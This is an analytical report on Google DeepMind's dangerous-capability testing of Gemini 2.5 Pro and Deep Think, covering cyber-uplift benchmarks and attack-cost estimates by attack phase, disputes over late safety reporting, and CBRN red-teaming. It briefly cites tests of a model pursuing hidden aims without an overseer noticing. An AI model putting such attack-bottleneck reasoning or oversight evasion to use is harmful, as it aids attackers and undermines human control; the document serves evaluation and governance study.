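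Google responded to the gap in its Gemini 2.0 documentation mainly by promising to fill it. According to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that safety was a "top priority" and that more documentation was coming, including for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the model card that followed in April, Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". Google DeepMind's equivalent notice in the 9 May version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview card mentioned only the technical report. The first separate report, for Gemini 3 Pro, appeared seven months after the promise.

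## Gemini 2.5 Pro: the first cyber alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to cross one of the framework's alert thresholds, according to Google DeepMind's published results. The alert concerned cyberattacks. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the CCL, but thought an updated version might do so within months.

Version 2.0 of the framework, which applied at the time, had two cyber levels. A model would reach Cyber Autonomy Level 1 if it could drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security, for instance by automating them. The alert was for the other level, Cyber Uplift Level 1, which required a tenfold cut in the cost of high-impact attacks, such as stealing sensitive data from a well-defended organisation or disrupting critical national infrastructure on a large scale.

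### What an attack costs

Rodriguez and colleagues, who saw cheaper attacks as AI's main danger in cybersecurity, proposed tracking the cost of a basket of typical cyberattacks, much as a price index tracks the cost of a basket of typical goods. The basket would be updated as attackers change their methods, and the index would estimate how much cheaper AI had made the attacks.

To find out which parts of an attack cost the most, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security specialists to study 13 damaging attacks since 2010, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. Each specialist took two cases. For every phase, they estimated the working days and direct spending that a typical Google security expert would need to repeat the attack without AI tools. A second specialist either made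 separate estimates for the same case or commented on the first set. The researchers valued the experts' time using a salary of $500,000 and called any phase that accounted for at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Cases where it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the tools for the attack | 36% | 9 |
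| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to break in | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directs the affected systems from outside | 6% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data, causes damage or pursues another final aim | 18% | 5 |

The averages hide large differences between campaigns. The final phase took 18% of the cost on average, but only 11% without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, which implies that this phase made up nearly all of SolarWinds' cost. A model that was excellent at preparing tools would therefore have saved the SolarWinds attackers very little.

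By these figures, a tenfold reduction in cost is a hard standard to meet. If AI made weaponisation free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. AI would have to make the five most expensive phases free to cut the cost to a tenth.

The estimates come from ten people at one company and describe what an attack would cost an expert. They are less useful for judging how much a model helps an amateur, who may be unable to complete some phases however much they spend.

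### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented, including the $400,000 that the attack costs without the model's help. For a real model, specialists would have to use their judgement to set the percentages in the middle column.

| Phase | Cost without the model | Share the model removes | Cost left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | $60,000 | 50% | $30,000 |
| Weaponisation | $200,000 | 40% | $120,000 |
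| Delivery | $20,000 | 50% | $10,000 |
| Exploitation | $40,000 | 25% | $30,000 |
| Installation | $10,000 | 50% | $5,000 |
| Command and control | $20,000 | 50% | $10,000 |
| Actions on objectives | $50,000 | 20% | $40,000 |
| **Total** | **$400,000** | **39%** | **$245,000** |

The model saves the attackers $155,000. To reach Cyber Uplift Level 1, it would have to reduce the total cost to $40,000, which is what the final phase alone still costs. If an update removed 90% of the cost of weaponisation instead of 40%, the total would fall to $145,000, which is still less than a threefold reduction. A model can therefore improve greatly at one skill and remain well short of the level, because the attackers still have to pay for everything else.

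The result also depends on the starting cost. In the May 2025 version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google DeepMind said it measured the reduction against what attackers could do with 2024 AI tools. If those tools had already cut the cost of the invented attack to $300,000, a new model would have to lower it to $30,000, and the first $100,000 of savings would not count. Version 3.0 of the framework dropped this baseline in September 2025.

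### From costs to hacking challenges

Google DeepMind can't run real attacks to measure how much effort a model saves attackers, so it tests models on hacking challenges instead. It used two sets for Gemini 2.5.

The autonomous offence suite, the older of the two, combines the three sets of capture-the-flag challenges that Google DeepMind had used since Gemini 1.0: InterCode-CTF (easy), the company's own set (medium) and Hack The Box (hard). The results are relevant only to the autonomy level. A model that does badly on these challenges can't automate whole attacks, but it might still save a human attacker a lot of time in phases that they don't cover.

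For uplift, the company used the challenges that Rodriguez and colleagues had selected from an outside supplier. It called this collection the key skills benchmark and described four skills:

- Reconnaissance: finding information and applying it to a security problem.
- Tool development: designing and writing specialised security software.
- Tool use: doing routine tasks with both common and specialised tools.
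- Operational security: staying hidden during an operation and after it.

Rodriguez and colleagues wanted this breadth because most tests of AI hacking focused on finding and exploiting weaknesses. They thought these tests neglected tasks where models already showed promise, such as gathering information and avoiding detection.

The benchmark has 48 challenges. Google DeepMind rates 8 as easy (college student level), 28 as medium (graduate student level) and 12 as hard (experienced cybersecurity professional level). It based these ratings on expert judgement and comparison with public challenges. A medium challenge typically takes several steps, while a hard one requires several separate insights and substantial work to apply them. The May model card gives the total as 50, probably because it includes the two trivial challenges.

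The benchmark could understate or overstate uplift, which is the help a person gets from using the model. The model works alone in these tests, but a person could correct the small command errors that often made Gemini 2.0 Flash fail, so the scores might understate the help an attacker would get. They might also overstate it, because the challenges test individual bottleneck tasks, as Google DeepMind later explained in its Gemini 3 Pro report. An attacker on a real network has to complete many such tasks in the right order, often while defenders are trying to stop the attack.

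### One success is enough

In each attempt, a program prompts the model to think about and adjust its plan, and lets it run commands and scripts. As in the Gemini 1.0 tests, Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, but it now allows more attempts. For the technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, the number ranged from 10 to 50. By the Gemini 3 Pro report, it ranged from 10 to 200, depending on the model and the difficulty.

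If a model has probability p of succeeding in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The number of attempts can make a large difference to the score:

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

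A model with a 2% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt will probably fail with 10 attempts and almost certainly succeed with 200, even though its ability is the same in both cases.

Such a lenient rule makes sense because the purpose is to find out what a model can do at its best, and a single genuine success demonstrates the ability. Better prompts may also turn a rare success into a common one. Google DeepMind said it gave newer models more attempts in order to learn more about difficult tasks with a low chance of success. Extra attempts also make failure more informative. If a model fails all 50 attempts at a challenge, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%, but after 200 straight failures the limit is about 1.5%.

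The drawback is that a score of six out of 12 doesn't show how reliable the model is. It could have solved all six challenges nearly every time or each of them once in 50 attempts. Reliability affects an attacker's budget because someone has to set up each attempt and, outside a test, recognise which one worked. A failed attempt on a real network may also alert the defenders.

### The scores

Google DeepMind published cyber results for several versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The May model card covers the March experimental version and the May preview version. The technical report covers versions up to the one from 5 June but does not make clear whether each score comes from a single version. The Deep Think results come from that model's own card.

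| Challenges solved | 2.5 Pro, March | 2.5 Pro, May | 2.5 Pro, up to June | 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence suite: easy | 75 of 76 | Not tested | 74 of 76 | 73 of 76 |
| Offence suite: medium | 10 of 13 | Not tested | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Offence suite: hard | 1 of 13 | Not tested | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Key skills: easy | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Key skills: medium | 11 of 28 | 13 of 28 | 14 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
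| Key skills: hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Deep Think was the first model to solve every medium challenge in the offence suite. Gemini 1.5 Pro had solved four of them. But not all of this improvement came from newer models. Google DeepMind noted in the May card that Gemini 1.5 Pro itself now scored much higher than its published results, probably because of further training and better scaffolding.

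By this stage the suite was of little use for comparing models because the hard challenges were still too difficult and the others had become too easy. Google DeepMind retired it before the Gemini 3 Pro report.

The key skills benchmark left more room for improvement. Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved 9 of the same 48 challenges under its 30-command limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 21 in March and 27 by June. In the technical report, Google singled out the model's "surprisingly high aptitude" on the hard challenges. Small score differences between versions mean little. The May version solved one fewer easy challenge than the March version and two more medium ones, and Google DeepMind considered the two roughly equal.

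Staff also checked samples of the models' work, partly with the help of AI, for cheating and for faults in the test environments. They found nothing they thought would invalidate the results. The Deep Think tests used a preliminary version of its problem-solving method, with a slightly different prompt from the public product's. Google DeepMind did not think these differences meaningfully affected its assessment.

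### Four hard challenges or six?

Deep Think, which spends longer on each problem, solved four of the hard key skills challenges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved six. These scores are not directly comparable because they come from different versions of the benchmark. After the technical report, Google DeepMind made a few of the challenges more realistic, which also made them harder and lowered the scores of older models. According to the Deep Think card, Deep Think did better than the Gemini 2.5 Pro versions on the revised benchmark.

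In November 2025, Google DeepMind again reported a score of six out of 12, this time for "Gemini 2.5 models" in general. It did not say which model achieved that score or why the score was higher than Deep Think's.

| Source | Model | Hard challenges solved | Attempts per hard challenge | Challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May model card | 2.5 Pro, March and May versions | 4 of 12 | Not given | Original |
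| Technical report | 2.5 Pro, up to June | 6 of 12 | 30 to 50 | Original |
| Deep Think model card | 2.5 Deep Think | 4 of 12 | 50 | Revised |
| Gemini 3 Pro report | "Gemini 2.5 models" | 6 of 12 | 100 for 2.5 Pro, 200 for 2.5 Flash | Probably revised |

The number of attempts most likely explains the November figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro now had twice as many as Deep Think, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had four times as many. If each model had a 2% chance per attempt on three hard challenges, it would solve an average of about 1.9 of them with 50 attempts at each, 2.6 with 100 and 2.9 with 200. The extra attempts would add about one solved challenge, and chance could easily account for another. Google DeepMind may also have repeated the score from the technical report, in which case the figure referred to the easier version of the challenges.

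Google DeepMind warned against strict comparisons because the models also differed in how long each attempt could last and which tools they had. The published figures don't show that Deep Think was worse at hacking than Gemini 2.5 Pro, nor do they show how much better it was.

### Why the alert did not mean a critical level

The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold by solving four hard challenges and 11 medium ones. Google DeepMind did not publish the threshold, so readers know only that these results were enough to cross it.

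Google DeepMind based its conclusion that the model had not reached the CCL mainly on the hard challenges, which it considers the most representative of real attacks. In the May card, it wrote that the model still struggled with "most" of them, but it changed this to "many" in the technical report, after the score had risen to six. On the autonomy level, it wrote that the model could not "consistently complete" roughly half of the medium and hard challenges. The scores were weaker than this wording suggests, because on the key skills benchmark the model had failed 20 of the 40 medium and hard challenges in every attempt and may have solved some of the others only once.

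The verdict is plausible because a tenfold reduction would leave only a tenth of an attack's original cost, and even a modest amount of expert work can use that up. A model that fails half of the hard challenges on every attempt would probably leave human experts a lot of work. The alert was also reasonable, because another advance as large as the last would have left few hard challenges unsolved. Gemini models had gone from failing nearly all professional-level challenges in the previous generation, at least in the test of Flash, to solving a third of them and then half.

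But outsiders can't check how Google DeepMind got from the scores to its verdict. It did not publish an estimate of how much effort Gemini 2.5 Pro would save attackers in any phase. It also grouped the key skills scores by difficulty rather than by skill, although Rodriguez and colleagues had published a breakdown by skill for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If all six hard challenges tested the same skill, the model might make one phase much easier without affecting the others. If they were spread across the four skills, the model could save attackers more effort. Google DeepMind explained in the Deep Think card that cybersecurity experts make the final decision after considering the scores and individual attempts.

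Outside testers also spent several weeks testing the May version on simulated company networks, in some cases with incomplete information or active defences. They looked at whether it could improve attackers' skills and whether it could speed up repetitive work, which would allow more attacks. *Gemini 2.5* reports that they found the model capable at cybersecurity tasks and markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. This supports the finding of a large improvement, but the published summary has no scores or estimate of cost savings. The testers could turn off the adjustable safety filters but otherwise used the model much as a customer would. If it refused some of their requests, they may have underestimated what it could do without safeguards.

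Interim results from outside testing suggested that Deep Think's cyber abilities were similar to those of earlier models. Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think, like Gemini 2.5 Pro, was above the alert threshold but below the CCL.

### What Google did next

In response to the alert, Google DeepMind planned to test cyber abilities more often and speed up work on safeguards. The alert did not block the model's release, and the framework did not require it to.

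The alert affected which tests Google DeepMind repeated on the May version. The March version had not triggered an alert for CBRN, AI research or the risk of models undermining human control, so Google DeepMind relied on the March results in those areas. Cyber uplift had triggered one, so it ran the key skills benchmark again. For the technical report, it ran the full set of tests in all four areas, this time because the model was so much better than Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also tested Deep Think's cyber abilities and found that neither model had reached the CCL.

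The company published much less about its safeguards. It said in June that it was accelerating them, and wrote in the Deep Think card in August that it had "deployed mitigations" for cyber uplift. The card describes the safeguards against CBRN misuse in some detail, including monitoring, account suspensions and tests with jailbreaks, but does not explain which of them also covered cyberattacks or how well they worked against them. Readers could therefore confirm that the company had done the extra testing, but not that it had added protection against cyberattacks.

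Google DeepMind also expected the hard challenges to become too easy soon. It worked with the same supplier on a more realistic set of challenges that simulates complete attacks. It first reported results on this set for Gemini 3 Pro.

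## Gemini 2.5 Pro: the late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety document. It published a model card on 16 April, but the card contained no results from the Frontier Safety Framework's tests. Google first published detailed results on 28 April, almost five weeks after the release. Critics accused the company of reporting too little and too late, and of breaking promises to governments.

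### What Google published, and when

TIME's coverage of the dispute that August gives the dates of the release and the first two versions of the card. The Fortune article *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) dates the technical report to late June.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google published | Results of the framework's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
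| 25 March | 0 | Announcement of the experimental version | None |
| 16 April | 22 | Model card | None, though the card names the tests |
| 28 April | 34 | Longer card of 17 pages | Results of specific tests |
| 9 May | 45 | Card updated to cover the 6 May version | Results for the March version and a repeat of some cyber tests |
| Late June | About 90 | Technical report | Results of a new full round of tests, with a summary of outside testing |

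The 16 April card has seven numbered pages, mostly about the model's design, training data and benchmark scores. Google DeepMind listed the framework's tests among the evaluations it had done, but gave no scores for them and did not say whether the model had reached any CCL. It said that an internal body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, had made the release decision, but not what evidence on dangerous capabilities the council had seen.

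The card's only safety figures were five automated scores comparing the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro. In text conversations, for example, the model broke Google's content rules at a rate 3.6 percentage points lower than 1.5 Pro did. Such tests check whether a model produces forbidden material, such as hate speech, when a user asks for it, not how much it could help someone attack a power grid.

Within a month, Google DeepMind recalculated these figures with improved tests for the May card. For the same March model, the reduction in text violations grew from 3.6 points to 7.0, while the gain in following instructions safely shrank from 12.6 points to 4.3.

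Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the first card "meager documentation". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), also for Fortune, quotes him as seeing in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reports that TechCrunch, a technology news site, found other experts who agreed, including Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the research group IAPS. The criticism was fair, because the April card did not show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at hacking than its predecessor or disclose that it had set off an alert.

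The expanded card of 9 May defines seven CCLs across four domains (weapons, hacking, AI research and misalignment), describes the tests for each, and reports that the model had not reached any of the seven levels. The model passed two of five tests of stealth, which means pursuing a hidden aim without an overseer noticing. It also passed two of 11 tests of situational awareness, the ability to work out relevant facts about its own setup and use them.

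The expanded card's summary table marks the level for accelerating AI research as not reached, but the detailed answer is "Likely no", because Google DeepMind had no dedicated test for it. The company relied instead on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that take human experts several hours. The table gives an average score of 0.73, where 1 is a good human-written solution, while the text puts the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance. Google DeepMind had recalculated the table's figure for the May update and did not explain how to reconcile the two.

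The expanded card also left out the alert thresholds, the test dates and the findings of outside testers. It contained very little on chemical weapons, because Google DeepMind's staff had left open-ended questions about chemical risks to the outside testers. The only chemistry results it gave came from multiple-choice tests of knowledge that an attacker would need but that would not be enough for an attack. The criticism that the report was thin applies fully to the first card but only partly to the expanded one, which gave more detail on the framework's tests than Google had published for Gemini 2.0.

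### What Google had promised

Within days of the release, Google was accused of breaking its promises. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, called the launch "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety. It argued that without a report, the public could not know whether Google had tested the model at all. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) set out those promises.

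The first dates from July 2023, when Google and other AI companies voluntarily committed at the White House to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". According to the full text of the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the reports should cover the safety evaluations conducted, including tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as companies can responsibly disclose them.

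A model was in scope if it was "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. Google advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and the April card showed it ahead of its rivals on most of them. It trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one software engineering test, 63.8% to 70.3%, but a model can be more powerful overall without leading on every test.

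The promise has no deadline, so publishing a report a month after release does not break it. But two other passages support the critics. One states that the reports are meant to help users understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and a report that arrives after weeks of public use serves that purpose badly. The other, in the introduction, describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", which includes testing them and making the results public. A reader could reasonably take this to mean results before release, but it is a statement of principle, and the numbered commitment that follows does not repeat the timing.

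In October 2023 Google also accepted a voluntary code from the G7 group of large economies, with a similar promise to report on capabilities and limitations. The next set of promises came on 21 May 2024, when 16 companies including Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has three paragraphs that matter here:

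- Paragraph I: companies will assess the risks of their frontier models at several stages, "including before deploying that model or system". They should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- Paragraph VII: companies will "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their risk assessments and related commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
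- Paragraph VIII: companies will explain "how, if at all, external actors", such as governments, take part in assessing the risks of their models.

Only the first of these sets a time, and it applies to the assessment, not to publication. The signatories also affirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations, but they gave no date. The UK government's press release announcing the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, described a commitment to "public transparency on their approaches to frontier AI safety". That wording fits a general account of a company's methods at least as well as it fits a report on each model.

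Neither the White House nor the Seoul text required Google to publish on or before 25 March. In April, Google's spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion the company had reneged was "inaccurate", and the two texts support that as far as the date is concerned. The report was still late, because such reports were supposed to inform people who were deciding whether and how to use the model. A strict same-day rule might push companies to rush their tests. A short delay announced in advance would avoid that, but Google had not announced one.

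### The "experimental" label

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave the company's main explanation for the delay. On 3 April she told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release, and that Google released such versions in a limited way to collect feedback and improve the model. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card about them when the production version launched.

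Days before the interview, according to TIME, Google had expanded the model's release to all of Gemini's hundreds of millions of free users. It wrote on X that "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

The label was also a poor guide to the model itself and did not affect the harm someone could do with it. The April card calls the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", although the benchmark scores came from a version whose technical name marks it as experimental. In the May card, Google DeepMind renamed the same model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" to distinguish it from its successor.

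The pledges also make no exception for experimental releases. The White House text refers to public releases and the Seoul text to deployment, and a model open to every free user fits both. Doshi's explanation gives a reason for Google's schedule, but it does not show that the pledges excluded experimental releases.

### Did the testing come first?

Reporting finished tests late is a less serious failing than releasing a model before its tests are finished. Bankston thought the missing results suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". He also considered a more innocent explanation, that Google had finished testing but now withheld results until a model was available to all its users.

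On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the model had undergone "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before its release. According to the April card, development evaluations track a model during and after training, while assurance evaluations are run by staff outside the development team and inform the release decision. The published results of both mainly concern whether the model follows Google's content rules. Google's statement did not mention the framework's tests for dangerous capabilities, so it could be true and still not answer Bankston.

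In the April card, Google DeepMind wrote that evaluations "were held prior to release" and included the framework's tests in the list that followed. In the May card, it removed "prior to release" from the corresponding sentence and moved the framework's tests from the list to a separate section. Google DeepMind did not explain these changes, which may be only editorial, but they removed the only published statement that placed the framework's tests before the launch.

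The May card also gives another argument that the release was safe. Google DeepMind wrote that its Gemini 2.0 results had already made it confident that the next generation would probably stay below the CCLs. The company sets its alert thresholds low enough to cover models developed before the next round of tests, so by this reasoning it could release Gemini 2.5 Pro before running the framework's tests on it.

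The prediction was right, since Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached no CCL. But the method calls for new tests whenever a model is an exceptional jump in capability, and Google was promoting this one as a large advance. If the tests came after the launch, the company learned of the cyber alert only when the public already had the model. Without test dates, outsiders can't tell whether that happened, or whether Google kept its Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment. Inferring the risks from an older model's results would be a weak way to keep that promise.

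Bankston also worried about Google's plan to publish a full technical report only once per model family. He feared that the company would stop reporting results for specialised versions, which can behave very differently from the original. Google did update the model card for its next general version, three days after the date in that version's name, but had only partially retested the model.

### The parliamentarians' letter

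The campaign group PauseAI UK renewed the dispute on 29 August by publishing an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. It had also protested outside the company's London office earlier that year. The letter had 60 signatories according to news reports, and the web page for *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. The signatories sit in the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and include Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies and had chosen Google because it was close by.

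The letter calls the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It overstates its case in places, such as when it objects that only a "minimal" card appeared a month after the release but doesn't mention the expanded card or the technical report, both public by August. Its central charge is narrower and much stronger. It accuses Google of breaking paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments by refusing to tell journalists whether government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, had tested the model.

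The expanded card in April referred to "third party external testers" without naming any. Google named testers only when TIME asked about the letter, five months after the release. It confirmed that it had shared the model with the UK institute and with other groups, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and added that the UK institute had received the model only after 25 March.

Giving the institute the model late did not in itself break the Seoul commitments, which let companies decide when outside evaluation is appropriate. The commitments single out a company's "home government", which is that of the country where it has its headquarters, in Google's case the United States. The delay still mattered because the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to launch. Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to test.

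Google's silence is harder to defend. Paragraph VIII has no exception for commercial secrets, and it lists governments among the groups whose role a company must explain. Google could argue that the paragraph does not require names or set a deadline, and that the technical report had described some of the outside testing by June. But for five months the public could not find out whether any government had examined the model. This accusation has better support in the text than any other claim that Google broke a pledge.

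The letter asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their work. Google's spokesperson replied that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone "rigorous safety checks". The statements that TIME and Fortune quoted included no timetable.

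## Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: the weapons alert

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and its model card on 1 August 2025, whereas the safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out after the model. In the card, Google DeepMind reported the first CBRN alert for any Gemini model and said it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL. It released the model with extra safeguards while it continued to study whether the model had reached that level.

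Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) explains that Deep Think generates many ideas at once, then revises or combines them before answering. The model is a faster variant of a system that had just reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. At launch, only subscribers to Google's Ultra plan could use it, with a fixed number of prompts a day. The plan cost $250 a month, according to Willison's *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025).

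### Why Google ran the full tests

The framework's rule on exceptional jumps in capability applied to Deep Think because Google DeepMind saw "exceptional differences" between it and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Deep Think scored 34.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6%. On the 2025 Olympiad problems, the scores were 60.7% and 31.6%.

The company therefore tested the model in all four of the framework's domains. Like Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think exceeded the cyber alert threshold. In AI research, it averaged 0.96 on RE-Bench, just short of a good human-written solution, and remained below the alert threshold. It did not reach either CCL for undermining human control, although outside testing in that area was still unfinished at launch.

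Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) defined the CBRN level then in force. To reach it, a model had to be able to "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", which are technical procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses. The help also had to produce a substantial increase in that person's ability to cause a mass casualty event, compared with someone who used no generative AI. Google DeepMind put no number on "significantly" or "substantial".

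Gemini 2.5 Pro had not triggered a CBRN alert that spring. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card, Google judged that the model gave "incremental uplift" over searching the web but did not reliably get anyone past the hardest steps. That result was supposed to rule out the CCL until the next regular tests, but less than three months later Google had a model that might have reached it. Either Deep Think was a much larger advance in this field than Google expected, or Google's new tests found abilities that the old ones had missed.

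### Multiple-choice questions

Google DeepMind used three sets of multiple-choice questions written by outside groups. Seven weeks before the release, Ho and Berg (2025) examined all three in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

- The virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asks how to fix problems in complex laboratory work. It draws on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and seldom write down.
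- LAB-Bench, from the research laboratory FutureHouse, covers general biology research. Google DeepMind used three parts of it, on laboratory protocols, cloning and biological sequences.
- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy tests hazardous knowledge in biology (1,273 questions) and chemistry (408 questions).

Deep Think scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every set. Each score was an average over 100 runs, with the answer choices in a different order each time so that a model could not gain by favouring a particular position. Google DeepMind had described Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores as "statistically higher" than its predecessors', but described Deep Think's only as "higher".

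Such questions are most useful when a model fails them, because a model without the basic knowledge is unlikely to be much help with a weapon. A model that passes may still be unable to guide anyone through the work.

Ho and Berg considered the virology test by far the most informative of the three. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. That figure can't be used as a passing score for Deep Think because Google DeepMind used an earlier version of the test, in which each question had a single correct choice.

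They were less impressed by the other two tests. LAB-Bench's developers wrote its protocol questions by inserting errors into published procedures and asking models to spot them, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Many questions in the weapons proxy set resembled a science quiz. AI systems already scored near the maximum on both, so a few more points would be weak evidence of danger. By August 2025, then, these scores could no longer show that a leading model was safe, and they couldn't show that it was dangerous either.

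### Open-ended questions

In the second type of test, the model wrote answers to questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Some were questions a newcomer might ask, and others would challenge a specialist with a PhD and years of experience. The questions covered different kinds of attacker, equipment and intended harm. Experts judged whether the answers were accurate, complete and usable in practice.

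This is closer to what an attacker would want from a model, because the model has to produce an explanation instead of recognising the right one. Google DeepMind also reused prompts it had given earlier models, so the experts could compare the answers directly. They found Deep Think's answers often more detailed and sometimes more accurate. In certain fields, some were more precise, more realistic and potentially usable, but the model did not "consistently or completely" overcome all the main obstacles.

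The company had used almost the same words about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not set off an alert. It didn't publish scores for either model's written answers, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

The format also has limits, because each question dealt with one short step and an attack requires many steps that fit together. An amateur, unlike an expert, may also not know which of two confident answers to trust. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind left open-ended questions on chemistry to outside testers.

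### Expert red-teaming

For Deep Think, Google DeepMind added a more thorough exercise in which eight internal and seven external experts examined specific scenarios from beginning to end, considering what a person with few resources would need at each stage. The company chose the scenarios after early tests suggested where the model might be strongest, then asked the experts how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model and how much time they would save.

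The experts estimated that the model gave "substantial uplift" in some parts of the process compared with web searches. This exercise and the model's general abilities were the main reason for the alert.

Unlike fixed questions, red-teaming lets an expert follow up, challenge a vague answer and check whether advice at one stage helps at the next. But the result was still an estimate by 15 people, and no amateur tried to do the work, with or without the model. The experts also disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed in the first place, which matters a great deal because the level is defined by a "substantial increase" in ability.

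Suppose a project has four stages, all of which must succeed. The percentages here are invented and do not describe any weapon.

| Stage | Chance without a model | With help at stages 1 and 2 | With help only at stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 (the bottleneck) | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Whole project** | **0.2%** | **0.6%** | **2%** |

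Large improvements at the two easier stages triple the chance of success, but the project still fails more than 99% of the time. Help only at the bottleneck makes success ten times as likely. An expert could fairly say the middle column shows substantial uplift in some stages and still doubt that the model had reached the CCL.

The added risk also depends on the unaided chance. If that chance were one in 5,000 instead of one in 500, the same tripling would add only a tenth as much risk. Google DeepMind did not publish the experts' estimates or say whether it defined a substantial increase in relative or absolute terms.

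The new exercise also makes it hard to say how much more capable Deep Think was than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind said that working with the experts had made it better at finding both areas of significant uplift and remaining gaps, but it had not reported a comparable exercise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the same 15 people had studied that model, they might have found some of the same uplift, which would mean the spring tests were too weak to justify reassurance.

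### Outside testers

A few specialist groups also tested the model, including in chemistry. Their independence is useful mainly because they may examine areas the company's staff did not. They had tested earlier Gemini models too and generally found that those models could summarise information and suggest broad strategies but could not turn that knowledge into complete, error-free instructions.

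The first results for Deep Think were mixed. The model handled complex and abstract questions well, planned better than its predecessors and sometimes gave specific advice that a person could act on. But it was inconsistent, and only an expert would notice some of its mistakes. Such mistakes are an obstacle for the low-resourced attacker in the CCL's definition, but much less of one for a trained scientist, who could correct them.

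These results were interim, and Google DeepMind released the model before the groups had finished. It did not name the groups in the model card or publish their scores. Their summary, "some increase in capabilities" with limitations similar to those of earlier models, sounds less alarming than the red-teamers' finding. Both can be true, because a model can help substantially at some stages and still produce unreliable instructions for the whole process.

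### What Google concluded

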